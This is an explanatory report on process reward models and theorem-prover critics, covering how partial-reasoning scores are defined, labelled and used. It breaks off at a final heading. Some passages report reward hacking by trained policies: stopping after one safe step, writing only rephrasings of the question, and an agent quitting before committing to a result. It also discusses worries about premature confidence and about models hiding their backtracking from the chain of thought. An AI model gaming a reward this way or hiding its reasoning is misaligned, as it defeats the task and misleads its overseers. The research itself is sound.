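# How Reliable Are Learned Critics That Score Unfinished Reasoning?

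## What a step critic is and where it is used

A step critic is a trained model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning before the reasoning is finished. Research papers usually call it a process reward model, or PRM. A second model, usually a large language model (a program trained to predict text), writes the reasoning, and developers use the critic's scores to choose among that model's attempts or to train it. Theorem-proving programs have long had a similar component that selects which unfinished proofs to work on further. In this report, "critic" refers to both kinds.

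A real solution shows why the scoring is hard. The problem is to find the odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t times t + 2 leaves remainder 1 on division by 23. OpenAI's GPT-4 got this right in only 5.8% of its attempts, according to Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. One successful attempt, shortened, goes like this (≡ means "leaves the same remainder on division by 23"):

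1. The condition is t(t + 2) ≡ 1.
2. Adding 1 to both sides gives (t + 1)² ≡ 2.
3. Try t + 1 = 3. The square is 9, which fails.
4. Try t + 1 = 5. The square is 25 ≡ 2, so t = 4 is a candidate.
5. But 4 is even, and the problem asks for an odd number.
6. If 5 is a square root of 2, so is −5. That gives t = −6, or 17 after adding 23.
7. 17 is odd, so the answer is 17.

A critic scoring the unfinished solution might see only lines 1 to 4. Everything in line 4 is true, and line 6 later uses the 5 it found to get −5. But line 4's candidate is not the answer, so a writer who stopped there would fail the problem. A critic trained to predict whether a line is true should score line 4 high. It is harder to predict whether the solution will end correctly, because that depends on the writer. A careful writer is close to the right answer at this point, while a hasty one is about to submit 4.

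The critic in that experiment approved every line, and ranked this solution first out of 1,860 attempts. (The researchers picked the example by hand, as they say themselves.)

### The vocabulary of written reasoning

The seven lines are a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. A step is one unit of that reasoning, usually one line. Splitting by line works better for algebra than for computer code, where a split can fall in the middle of a nested block. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that critics then give low scores to good fragments because of where the split falls.

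The prefix is the problem plus all the steps written so far. The policy is the model that writes the next step from the prefix. A rollout is one completion of a prefix, run to see whether it reaches the right answer. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts to finish the solution from line 4 and reaches 17 in six of them. The value of a prefix is the expected result if this policy finishes the work, so the estimate here is 6/8, or 0.75. If the same policy succeeded in only two of eight attempts from line 3, then line 4 raised the estimated value by 0.5, which is the progress that line made. These numbers are invented, but many critics are trained on labels calculated this way.

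Lines 3 and 4 each start a detour, a stretch of reasoning that the writer later abandons or corrects. A detour is useful if it makes success more likely, as the one through t = 4 clearly did. In line 6, the writer backtracks to the equation in line 2 and tries the other root.

An outcome reward depends only on the finished answer, so 17 earns 1 and anything else earns 0. According to *VeriGate* (2026), such a reward is hard to cheat when the answer check is trustworthy, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A step critic predicts which steps helped, but its predictions can be biased or wrong.

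### Formal proofs

In a formal proof, a program called a proof checker can verify every inference. Lean is a widely used language and checker of this kind. Here is a complete Lean proof:

```
example (p q : Prop) (hq : q) : p ∨ q := by
  right
  exact hq
```

The first line states the task, which is to prove "p or q" given two propositions p and q and a proof `hq` of q. The other two lines are tactics, single moves that the checker accepts or rejects. After each tactic, Lean reports the proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the facts available. The goal starts as `p ∨ q`. The tactic `right` picks the right-hand side, so the goal becomes `q`, and `exact hq` proves it.

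Lean also accepts `left` in place of `right`, since proving p is a valid way to prove "p or q". But the goal is then `p`, and because there are no facts about `p`, no sequence of tactics can finish the proof without going back. The checker guarantees that a move is legal, while a prover's critic estimates whether it was a good idea.

Written reasoning also lacks that guarantee. A step critic only predicts whether line 4 is correct and, often, whether it is promising. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly contrasts a learned verifier, which developers must train and a model can game, with a programmatic check, which needs no step labels.

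### Three uses, three prices for an error

The simplest use is best-of-N. The policy writes N complete solutions, the critic scores them, and the highest score wins:

y* = argmax R(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, N

Here x is the problem, yᵢ is the i-th solution and R is the critic's overall score. A step critic produces one number per step, so its users must choose how to combine these numbers into R. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct. With seven steps at 0.95 each, the product is about 0.70. If one step instead gets 0.3, for example because the critic scores a detour low, the product falls to 0.22.

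That could cause a good solution to be passed over, but the harm is limited to one bad pick on one problem. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured how often this happens across 23 sets of maths problems, with eight solutions per problem. At least one of the eight had the right answer 79.8% of the time. The best way of using the critic was to look only at its score for the last step, which picked a right answer 72.7% of the time. A majority vote without the critic picked a right answer 71.4% of the time.

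In guided decoding, the critic scores steps while the solution is still being written. The policy proposes several candidates for the next step, the critic scores them, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats. Beam search keeps several prefixes at once. Scoring errors matter more here because they affect which steps get written. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, point out that an unfairly low score can permanently remove a promising branch, while a false positive (a wrong step or solution that the critic scores as right) wastes computation on a branch that will fail.

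Their analysis also explains why more candidates are not always better. Each score is part true worth and part noise, so picking the highest score favours candidates whose noise happens to raise it. When most candidates are hopeless, there are many chances for noise to give one of them a high score.

In tests by Cinquin and colleagues, none of the guided decoding methods beat best-of-N, although they generated considerably more text. Guided decoding concentrates effort on partial solutions that look promising. Cinquin and colleagues suggest it did no better because it depends on mid-solution scores, which were less reliable than scores near the end. The study covers one policy paired with one critic, so it does not rule out better results with a better critic.

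The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes the policy produce high-scoring steps more often. If the critic scores steps wrongly, the policy can learn bad habits. In one experiment in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a small language model trained against a step critic learned to write a single correct opening step and then stop. The reward roughly tracked the weakest step in the response, so stopping after one safe step avoided the risk that a weaker step would lower it.

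The three uses differ in optimization pressure, the degree to which text is selected or trained to score well with the critic. Thousands of training updates apply far more pressure than choosing among eight finished solutions, so a flaw in the critic that is too rare to matter when choosing solutions can dominate the results of training.

### Where step feedback came from

Scoring unfinished work is older than language models. A chess program cannot search to the end of most games, so it looks some moves ahead and uses a formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate how good the resulting position is. Claude Shannon described how this could work in 1950. For language models, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced a critic that ranked complete solutions and learned only from whether the final answers were right. *Solving math word problems with process- and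 outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of step and outcome feedback, and used grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every step from there on as incorrect, which would include any later step that corrected the mistake. The resulting step critic was only slightly better at picking solutions than an outcome-trained one, with 14.1% wrong final answers against 14.8%. Surprisingly, the outcome-trained critic's predictions agreed with the step labels more often (85%) than with the outcome labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers suspected that checking steps was easier to learn than working out the answer, and warned that this might not hold outside such problems. They also tried selecting step by step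 instead of among whole solutions, and got slightly worse results.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, then repeated the comparison on much harder problems with far more data. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but did not, and negative otherwise. To make each label more useful, the team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current critic rated highly. For nearly all of the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step, so PRM800K has almost no labelled examples of good recovery from a mistake. The finished critic, choosing among 1,860 attempts per problem, picked a correct answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome-trained critic, and its lead widened as the number of attempts grew.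 This result made step critics popular, but it covers only best-of-N selection, because the team deliberately left out reinforcement learning.

### Step critics in 2025 and 2026

Human labels were expensive, and much of the field has moved to automatic ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common method, which runs several rollouts from a step and labels the step correct if at least one reaches the right answer. This test is lenient enough to accept detours, but it also accepts a real mistake whenever one rollout happens to recover from it.

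Step critics have also spread beyond maths. Zheng and colleagues list applications in code, database queries, translation, robotics, web-browsing agents, medicine and finance, where critics rerank finished answers, steer searches and supply training rewards. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a critic helps a model write software tests that expose bugs, and the search keeps the three highest-scoring partial paths at each step. Maths is still the usual test for critics. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares them by best-of-N and beam search on MATH500, the 500 problems that OpenAI held out for testing in 2023.

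Outside maths, it is less clear what makes a step good. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a critic for a system that alternates between searching documents, reasoning and answering. A language model labelled the steps, and the researchers compared its labels with those of a frontier model. Agreement, measured by κ (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answers but 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but they are the most similar to line 4.

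Critics used as rewards also need more supervision than the early results suggested. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit video with a mix of step and outcome rewards. After the 30th training update, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent still gathered evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. The fix was to use the step reward early and phase it out between updates 20 and 30.

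That agent had learned to linger, but most of the specific worries about step critics concern reasoning that is too direct or too confident. Another attempt at the problem of 17 was too confident. It gave the answer as 1 and claimed to have checked it, although 1 times 3 does not leave remainder 1. This is premature confidence, which means committing to a claim or an answer before the reasoning supports it. In this case, the critic did catch an earlier mistake in the algebra.

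One worry is that critics penalize useful detours, so a model learns to avoid the kind of trial that led to 17. Another is that critics reward premature confidence, because a firm statement can look like a finished argument. A third is that models trained against critics will keep backtracking but leave it out of the chain of thought, so a reader sees a clean derivation that doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

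## What a score on unfinished reasoning can mean

Whether these worries are justified depends on what the score measures, and researchers use "process reward" for several different quantities. A critic that predicts whether a line is true and one that predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer could give very different scores to line 4 of the solution that ended in 17, even if neither made errors.

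### Four quantities

Let x be the problem, s₁, s₂, … the steps, and hₜ the prefix that ends with step t. Correctness belongs to a single step:

c(sₜ) = 1 if sₜ is true and follows from hₜ₋₁, otherwise 0

A score on unfinished reasoning can have a meaning that doesn't depend on who writes the rest of the solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses this meaning and notes that other papers treat a critic as a predictor of eventual success.

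Value belongs to a prefix and a policy π together:

V_π(hₜ) = the probability that the final answer is correct if π continues from hₜ

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) defines the critic's target this way, with π in the formula. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the same probability but omits π from the notation, so it is easy to forget that the probability depends on the writer.

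Progress is the change in value that one step brings about:

A_π(sₜ) = V_π(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, this is usually called the advantage. It is negative when a step makes success less likely. *AgentPRM* (2025), which scores the actions of language-model agents, argues that a critic needs both value, which it calls "promise", and progress.

Distance counts the steps still to go:

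d(hₜ) = the smallest k for which some k further steps complete the solution

Suppose the only tactics available in the Lean proof of "p or q" are `left`, `right` and `exact hq`. The distance is 2 at the start and 1 after `right`. After `left` it is infinite, because none of these tactics can prove `p`. A state with a greater distance can also have a higher value. A long routine calculation may be many steps from its end but almost certain to succeed, whereas a proof one step from its end may be almost certain to fail if that step needs a clever idea. Distance matters mainly in theorem proving, for reasons explained later using the 17 problem.

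### One prefix, two values

Suppose a weak policy and a strong policy each make eight attempts to finish the same prefix. The weak one succeeds twice and the strong one six times, so the prefix's estimated value is 2/8 = 0.25 under the weak policy and 6/8 = 0.75 under the strong one. A prefix therefore has a definite value only for a specified policy.

After one more step, the weak policy succeeds in three of eight attempts, so the step's progress under that policy is 3/8 − 2/8 = 0.125. If the strong policy still succeeds in six of eight, the step's progress under the strong policy is 0. The step may have been a hint that only the weak policy needed.

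The measured progress of 0.125 may also have been luck. With eight rollouts, the standard error of an estimated value of 0.25 is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8), or about 0.15. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is larger, about 0.23, which is nearly twice the measured progress. Reducing that error to half the measured progress would take about 108 rollouts from each prefix. Eight is still a common choice because a dataset can contain millions of steps.

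### Three awkward steps

Three lines that a writer might add to the 17 solution show how the quantities differ. The first restates line 1. The second is line 6 with an arithmetic error: "That gives t = −6, or 16 after adding 23." The third is a guess, "The answer is 17", written right after line 1 with no derivation.

| Added line | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 1 | Unchanged | 0 |
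| Slip (16 for 17) | 0 | A little lower for a careful policy, much lower for a hasty one | Negative |
| Guess | Depends on the rules | 1, if only the answer counts | Everything that was missing |

The mistake is easy to repair because 16 is even and the problem asks for an odd number. A policy that checks its answer against the problem would redo the addition, but one that skips this check would submit 16.

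Distance is uninformative on all three lines because a complete solution to this problem fits on one line: 17 is odd, and 17 × 19 = 323 = 14 × 23 + 1. A writer could add that line to any unfinished prefix, so the distance is 1 almost throughout, whether or not the writer knows how to find it. This happens because a single step in written reasoning can contain anything. Distance is more informative when a fixed list of moves prevents such leaps.

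The table also shows why inferring one quantity from another is risky. One test in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies a step as correct or incorrect by how much the critic's score changes across it, using a threshold chosen on easy problems. The restatement is correct and doesn't change the score, but the slip, which is wrong, changes it very little when the policy is careful. The threshold has to fall in the narrow gap between these two changes, and the width of that gap depends on the policy.

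### Where the labels come from

A critic learns whichever quantity its training labels contain, and the labels come mostly from people, rollouts or another language model.

OpenAI's positive, neutral and negative labels mix correctness with progress. The restatement is neutral and the slip is negative. The guess is harder to label because even a neutral step had to be easy to check. A labeller could confirm 17 with one multiplication and might accept it, but checking a guessed count of seating arrangements would take a whole calculation, so that guess should be negative. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. In an early phase they built solutions by choosing among candidate steps, and Lightman and colleagues report that many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress.

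Labeling conventions differ most over true statements given without justification. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels by translating each step into Lean and marking the first one that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a widely used test in which people have marked the first wrong step of each solution, counts a missing justification as an error only if it undermines the solution. As training went on, the number of flags the *LeanPRM* critic placed before the human-marked step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The researchers suspect that the difference in conventions caused this but have not tested it directly. Formal labels can also reflect errors in the translation to Lean. One step used the true fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ but was labeled "theorem misapplication" because the Lean version cited the library's lemma in a form that Lean rejected.

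Rollouts avoid such rules by asking only what happens next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. For each step in about 440,000 solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight completions. The researchers then considered two kinds of label:

hard label = 1 if at least one completion is right, otherwise 0

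soft label = (number of right completions) / 8

In the worked example, the added step raises the soft label under the weak policy from 0.25 to 0.375. The hard label stays at 1, so it doesn't reflect this progress. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels anyway because these labels fitted standard language-model software. Training Mistral-7B against the resulting critic still raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training against an outcome-trained critic raised it to 31.3%.

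A little probability shows what a critic learns from each kind of label. The usual training loss rewards it for predicting the average label of similar prefixes. With soft labels, that average is the value V. With hard labels, it is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds:

1 − (1 − V)⁸

This scale measures the chance of success when the policy gets eight tries at completing a prefix and a correct answer is always recognized. A prefix with a value of 0.25, meaning that one try in four succeeds, scores about 0.90. A prefix containing a real error scores 0.57 if the policy recovers from it in just one try in ten.

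*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats the effect of the policy's later steps on a label as noise. It calls the label a false positive when a wrong step scores well because the policy later corrected itself, and a false negative when a correct step scores badly because the policy later failed. Both are errors if the label is meant to show whether the step is correct. But they are informative about value, because a mistake that the policy usually corrects does little harm to its chances of reaching the right answer.

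A language model can also judge the steps directly. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects besides maths, used a 70-billion-parameter model to sort steps into good, OK and bad. "Bad" included irrelevant and unverifiable steps as well as wrong ones, so a strict judge could reject the restatement and the guess along with the slip. The researchers kept everything up to the first bad step and discarded the rest. For *PRO-Step*, researchers relabelled 50 of the judge's solutions by hand and agreed with it on 84% of the steps. A separate check against a frontier model found much lower agreement on reasoning steps. The researchers attribute this to the question being asked, which was whether a passage contains "new useful information". That question is about progress, and its answer depends on what the writer would have done without the passage.

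*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and uses the probability that a language model assigns to each sign, rather than an explicit verdict. To test whether step j is the first error, it adds the log-probability of a minus after step j to the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step. Scoring several solutions together improved the judgments, but the combined score could become very high whenever the proposed error position was the same in every solution, regardless of where the real errors were, so the method needed a correction.

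### What each kind of label teaches

The most useful comparison comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained critics on labels from all three sources and tested them in two ways. Best-of-8 accuracy is the share of problems on which the critic picked a right answer from eight solutions. The ProcessBench error-finding score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions, where the critic has to find the first error, and accuracy on sound ones, so a critic that approves everything scores near zero.

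| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The critic trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, with the least training data, but it was worse at picking answers than the critic trained on the newer rollout labels. The differences in the best-of-8 column are small, and a plain majority vote beat all four critics with 66.2%. The human labels also covered different problems and solutions, so that row mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the data. The judge and the newer rollouts labelled the same solutions, which makes their comparison cleaner, and the judge was clearly better at finding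 errors.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by separating correctness from value, much as above. They argue that a rollout label estimates future success, while a process reward model should determine whether the current step is correct. Best-of-8 selection doesn't expose the difference because it checks only final answers. When the team examined solutions with correct answers by hand, they found that a substantial share contained a wrong step, and that the share grew with the difficulty of the problems. A critic that correctly gives such a solution a low score can get a worse best-of-8 result for doing so.

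To fix this, they kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the error at the same point. About 40% of the data survived, and a critic trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. After the filtering, hard labels did much better than soft ones, whereas before it there had been little difference. Performance got worse as the team made the hard labels stricter by requiring more of the eight completions to succeed. This makes sense if the target is correctness, because completions on a hard problem can have a low success rate even when every step so far is correct.

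Zhang and colleagues also found that some critics shift towards judging the final answer. For four public critics, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Common scoring rules take the minimum or the product of the step scores, so the score for the whole solution then depends heavily on its last step. The team attributes the shift to tuning critics for best-of-N selection.

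This evidence is suggestive, but a perfect value critic would also show part of the pattern. Once a solution has ended with a wrong answer, its value is 0, so no earlier score can be lower. The finding does establish that the minimum is a poor guide to where such a solution went wrong. Multiplying values is no better, because a successful solution whose value climbs from 0.25 to 0.375, 0.75 and 1 has a product of only 0.07. Zhang and colleagues found that critics trained on rollouts picked answers better when users looked only at the last score, while the product and the minimum suited critics trained on human or judge labels.

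### Measuring progress under another policy

Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove value from the labels. A few months earlier, in *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) had argued for nearly the opposite. They reasoned that the aim is to get right answers, and that a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover them. A critic should therefore measure whether a step helps, and they argued that the right measure of this is progress.

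They illustrate this with a beam search that can keep only two prefixes. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a very promising prefix. Another raises the chance by 0.20 from a less promising one. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and discards the prefix where the search was making progress, because value combines the merit of a step with the merit of everything before it.

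Progress also needs a policy, and the obvious choice turns out to be useless in training. Standard reinforcement learning from final answers already credits each step with its progress under the policy in training, so adding the same quantity as a reward changes nothing. Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress under a second policy μ (they call it the prover, but it is an ordinary language model and not a theorem-proving program). The total credit for a step is

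V_π(hₜ) + α · A_μ(sₜ)

where π is the policy in training and α sets the weight of the progress term.

If μ is so strong that it succeeds from almost any prefix, or so weak that it fails from almost any, progress is close to 0 and the steps all look alike. One way to build a stronger μ is to give the original policy K attempts and keep a right answer if there is one, which turns a value of V into 1 − (1 − V)ᴷ. In the worked example, the weak policy's value rose from 0.25 to 0.375. With K = 4, the values become 0.68 and 0.85, so progress grows from 0.125 to about 0.16. With K = 32, both values exceed 0.999 and progress shrinks to about 0.0001. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, K = 4 guided searches better than K = 2 or K = 32. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the weaker 9-billion-parameter model made a better μ than the 27-billion-parameter model did.

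A good μ needs more than strength. According to the paper's theory, it must also distinguish between the steps that π is likely to write, without ranking them too differently from π.

When Setlur and colleagues used a strong model's raw value as the reward, the policy learned to write only rephrasings of the question and solved nothing. Each rephrasing earned a high score because the strong model could still succeed after it, but its score for progress would have been 0.

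Beam search that included progress in its score was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome-trained critic. In reinforcement learning, including progress raised accuracy by more than 6% over the outcome-trained critic, and the policy needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. These results come from small models from 2024 on one set of maths problems, but the mechanism is directly relevant to detours. Rewarding only final answers discourages every step in a failed solution, while a progress reward can still encourage the helpful steps.

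### Is step feedback necessary?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, put part of this on a firmer footing. They proved that progress under any policy μ is a sound reward, in the sense that the policy which collects the most of it also gets the most right answers. For written solutions the reason is simple. Each step's progress is a difference between neighbouring values, so when the steps are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

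A_μ(s₁) + … + A_μ(s_T) = V_μ(finished solution) − V_μ(x)

The value of a finished solution is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of the problem before any reasoning doesn't depend on what the policy writes, so the policy can maximize the total change in value only by getting the answer right. If a detour lowers the value by 0.2 and a correction restores it, the two changes add up to 0.

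Raw values don't cancel when they are added up. Suppose a short, correct solution has values 0.75 and 1, for a total of 1.75. A padded solution restates the question four times at 0.75 each and then gives a wrong answer worth 0, for a total of 3. Maximizing the sum therefore favors the wrong solution. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that such cases exist, including one where the policy that maximizes value falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the full reward scale.

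Their theorem allows any μ, while Setlur and colleagues found that most choices of μ help little. These results are compatible because the theorem concerns which policy would win if the critic measured progress well and training ran to its end. But real critics make errors, and the theorem's guarantee weakens as solutions get longer and as the policy moves towards steps that are rare in the critic's training data. If the true differences in progress are around 0.0001, even tiny errors will hide them.

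The paper's main result, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, is a proof that step rewards inferred from the total reward of each solution are nearly as good as recorded ones. The method chooses a reward for every step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. For example, if a solution made of steps A and B succeeds and one made of A and C fails, the difference must come from B and C. Developers may therefore not need step labels, and the extra data required without them grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

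The proof shows that the data requirement depends on how many times more often, at most, a new policy chooses any single step in a given situation than the policy that produced the data. Researchers had assumed that the requirement would grow with the same ratio for a complete solution, which can be far larger. If the new policy chooses each of 20 steps twice as often, the complete solution becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common, but the largest single-step ratio may be only 2.

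This is less reassuring than it sounds for a chain of thought, because the "situation" there is the whole prefix. By the last step the prefix contains the entire solution, so the two ratios are practically the same. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note this themselves for text written token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Their result is more reassuring where different routes lead to the same situation, as happens with proof states in Lean.

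It also assumes a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied policies that gather their own data as they learn, and proved that they can need exponentially more data with outcome feedback than with step feedback. The paper also gives a simpler, more efficient method for settings where each action has a predictable effect. Adding a line to a text is such an action, so it is unclear how often language models would face the exponential gap. Theory therefore allows that step critics could help, but does not show that written reasoning needs them.

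### When an error is permanent

Many critics use a version of correctness that applies to the whole prefix. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state it formally. Let y(hₜ) be 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Then

y(hₜ₊₁) ≥ y(hₜ)

A prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues. The label of a complete solution is the highest label of any of its prefixes, so one wrong step makes the whole solution count as wrong. A reasonable motivation for this rule is that steps after an error build on it, and it is hard to say whether a valid deduction from a false line is correct.

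But the rule doesn't show whether a writer later corrects an error. Suppose two writers make the same slip in line 6 of the 17 solution. One notices in line 7 that 16 is even, redoes the addition and answers 17 in line 8, while the other carries on and answers 16. The values in this table are invented, but the error labels follow from the rule.

| | Line 5 | Line 6 (slip) | Line 7 | Line 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
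| Error label, slip repaired | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error label, slip left in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value, slip repaired | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value, slip left in | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The error labels are identical, so a critic that reproduced them perfectly would give the repair no credit. But the change in value distinguishes the two writers, because progress in line 7 is +0.4 for one and −0.4 for the other.

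*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) builds the same permanence into a probability. Its critic estimates h(t), the chance that step t goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The chance that the reasoning is still sound after step t is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

No factor exceeds 1, so S can never rise. The product that Lightman and colleagues used to score whole solutions has the same property. A critic could therefore give a correction a high score without raising the solution's total, which the earlier slip had lowered.

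Jia, Fang and colleagues train their critic without any step labels, which creates a different problem with the repaired solution. They know only that its final answer is right, so the whole solution gets the label 0, and by the rule every prefix must also be free of error. The slip in line 6 then counts as sound. They treat such cases as label noise and tested how much this noise affected the critic. Replacing 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones, still labelled correct, lowered the average ProcessBench score only from 64.3 to 62.0. That is a good result for finding first errors, but it doesn't show whether the critic recognizes a repair, because ProcessBench doesn't test what happens after the first error.

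Their first attempt at training also produced an extreme version of the drift that Zhang and colleagues described. That attempt applied the rule literally, taking the highest error probability of any prefix as the prediction for the whole solution. On flawed solutions, the critic soon predicted an error probability of almost zero at every early step, then a much higher one at the end. Because the last prefix contains the whole solution, the critic could satisfy the training objective by judging that prefix alone. The final method spreads the training signal across prefixes by using a weighted average that favours those most likely to contain an error.

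The paper limits its main argument to reasoning without self-correction, and an appendix acknowledges that later steps can repair earlier ones. Labels can account for such repairs, and the appendix outlines one way to adapt the critic. Before the critic scored each step, a program would delete the claims the writer had retracted and arrange the rest by what follows from what. The critic would score only this cleaned-up derivation, so its estimate of error could fall after a correction. Jia, Fang and colleagues present this as a concept and report no experiment on it. It would also require a reliable way to tell which lines the writer has withdrawn, which is hard when the writer switches from 16 to 17 without saying so.

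## How theorem provers learn to value partial proofs

A formal prover's search program records every proof state it reaches and every tactic it tries there, and it returns to an earlier state when a tactic leads nowhere, so there is no need to guess which steps have been withdrawn. But search time is limited, and any goal admits an unlimited number of tactics. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) also point out in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* that a tactic can easily produce an unprovable goal, whereas a weak move in chess often leaves the game playable. The search then wastes effort on that goal. Provers use critics to direct the search away from such goals.

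### One search, step by step

The system that Lample and colleagues built at Meta works in rounds. A small theorem is enough to follow it. This one takes the earlier "p or q" example and adds a second part:

```
example (p q r : Prop) (hq : q) (hr : r) : (p ∨ q) ∧ r := by
  constructor
  · right
    exact hq
  · exact hr
```

The tactic `constructor` splits an "and" into two goals, and each dot starts the proof of one of them. A search might find this proof as follows, with an invented score for the critic.

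1. The tree holds only the starting goal. The policy proposes `constructor`, `left` and `exact hr`. Lean rejects `left`, which needs an "or", and `exact hr`, which proves only r. The program adds `constructor` to the tree with its two new goals, `p ∨ q` and `r`.
2. The program selects both new goals, and the policy proposes tactics for each. `exact hr` finishes the goal `r`, which therefore gets the value 1. For `p ∨ q`, Lean accepts `left` and `right`, but neither finishes it. The critic reads this goal and scores it 0.6. The program multiplies the two values and records 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for `constructor`.
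3. The program tries `left`, so the goal becomes `p`. Lean rejects everything the policy proposes. The program marks the goal as invalid, gives it the value 0 and removes `left` from the tree. This round contributes 0 × 1 = 0 to `constructor`, whose average falls to 0.3.
4. The program tries `right`, and `exact hq` finishes the goal `q`. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

"Invalid" is a practical verdict. It means that Lean rejected every tactic the policy happened to propose, and some other tactic might have worked.

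In a larger tree the program must choose among many tactics at each goal. One rule that Lample and colleagues use, leaving out a correction for searches that run in parallel, picks the tactic t at goal g with the highest

Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √(total visits to g) / (1 + N(g, t))

Q(g, t) is the average value recorded for the tactic, P(t | g) is the probability the policy gives it, N(g, t) counts how often the search has chosen it, and c is a constant. The second term favours tactics that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a tactic's count grows, so the policy's probabilities matter most at first and the recorded values matter more later. The critic's scores are averaged into Q, and later rounds can correct a bad score.

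Proofs also need careful checking, because Lean's tactics sometimes build faulty ones that only Lean's kernel, a small core program, catches. The open-source prover in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) at first used an interface to Lean that skipped the kernel check. The interface accepted 12 incorrect proofs that the prover found for problems in MiniF2F, a standard test of 488 mostly competition-style problems.

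### When every subgoal needs a proof

The multiplication in round 2 reflects the main difference between proof search and a game. The prover may pick any tactic, but it must then prove every goal that tactic creates. A game program can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, but if a prover ignored an unlikely-looking subgoal that turned out to be impossible to prove, all its work on the others would be lost. The program therefore selects a whole partial proof in each round, with one tactic for each goal and all the goals that follow from it. Lample and colleagues call this structure a hypertree.

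If a tactic turns goal g into subgoals g₁ to gₖ, the value passed up the tree is

v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × … × v(gₖ)

Multiplying the subgoals' values gives the chance of proving them all if each value is a probability and the subgoals succeed or fail independently. Lample and colleagues assume independence for simplicity, but when it doesn't hold, the product can be too high or too low. For example, if two subgoals are each proved exactly when the policy finds the same lemma, and it finds that lemma half the time, the chance of proving both is 0.5, but the product is 0.25.

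The product can also be far too high. To prove 2 ≤ 5, a prover might look for some number m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Either goal is easy alone, because the prover can choose m to suit it. But choosing m = 7 for the first makes the second false. Both HyperTree Proof Search and NanoProof detect goals that share an undetermined quantity like m and keep them together as one state.

Many provers treat the full list of open goals as one state and work through it in order. Splitting the list into separate states lets a program divide its effort between subgoals and reuse a goal that turns up in several places, but it requires much more complex software.

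### What the critic learns to predict

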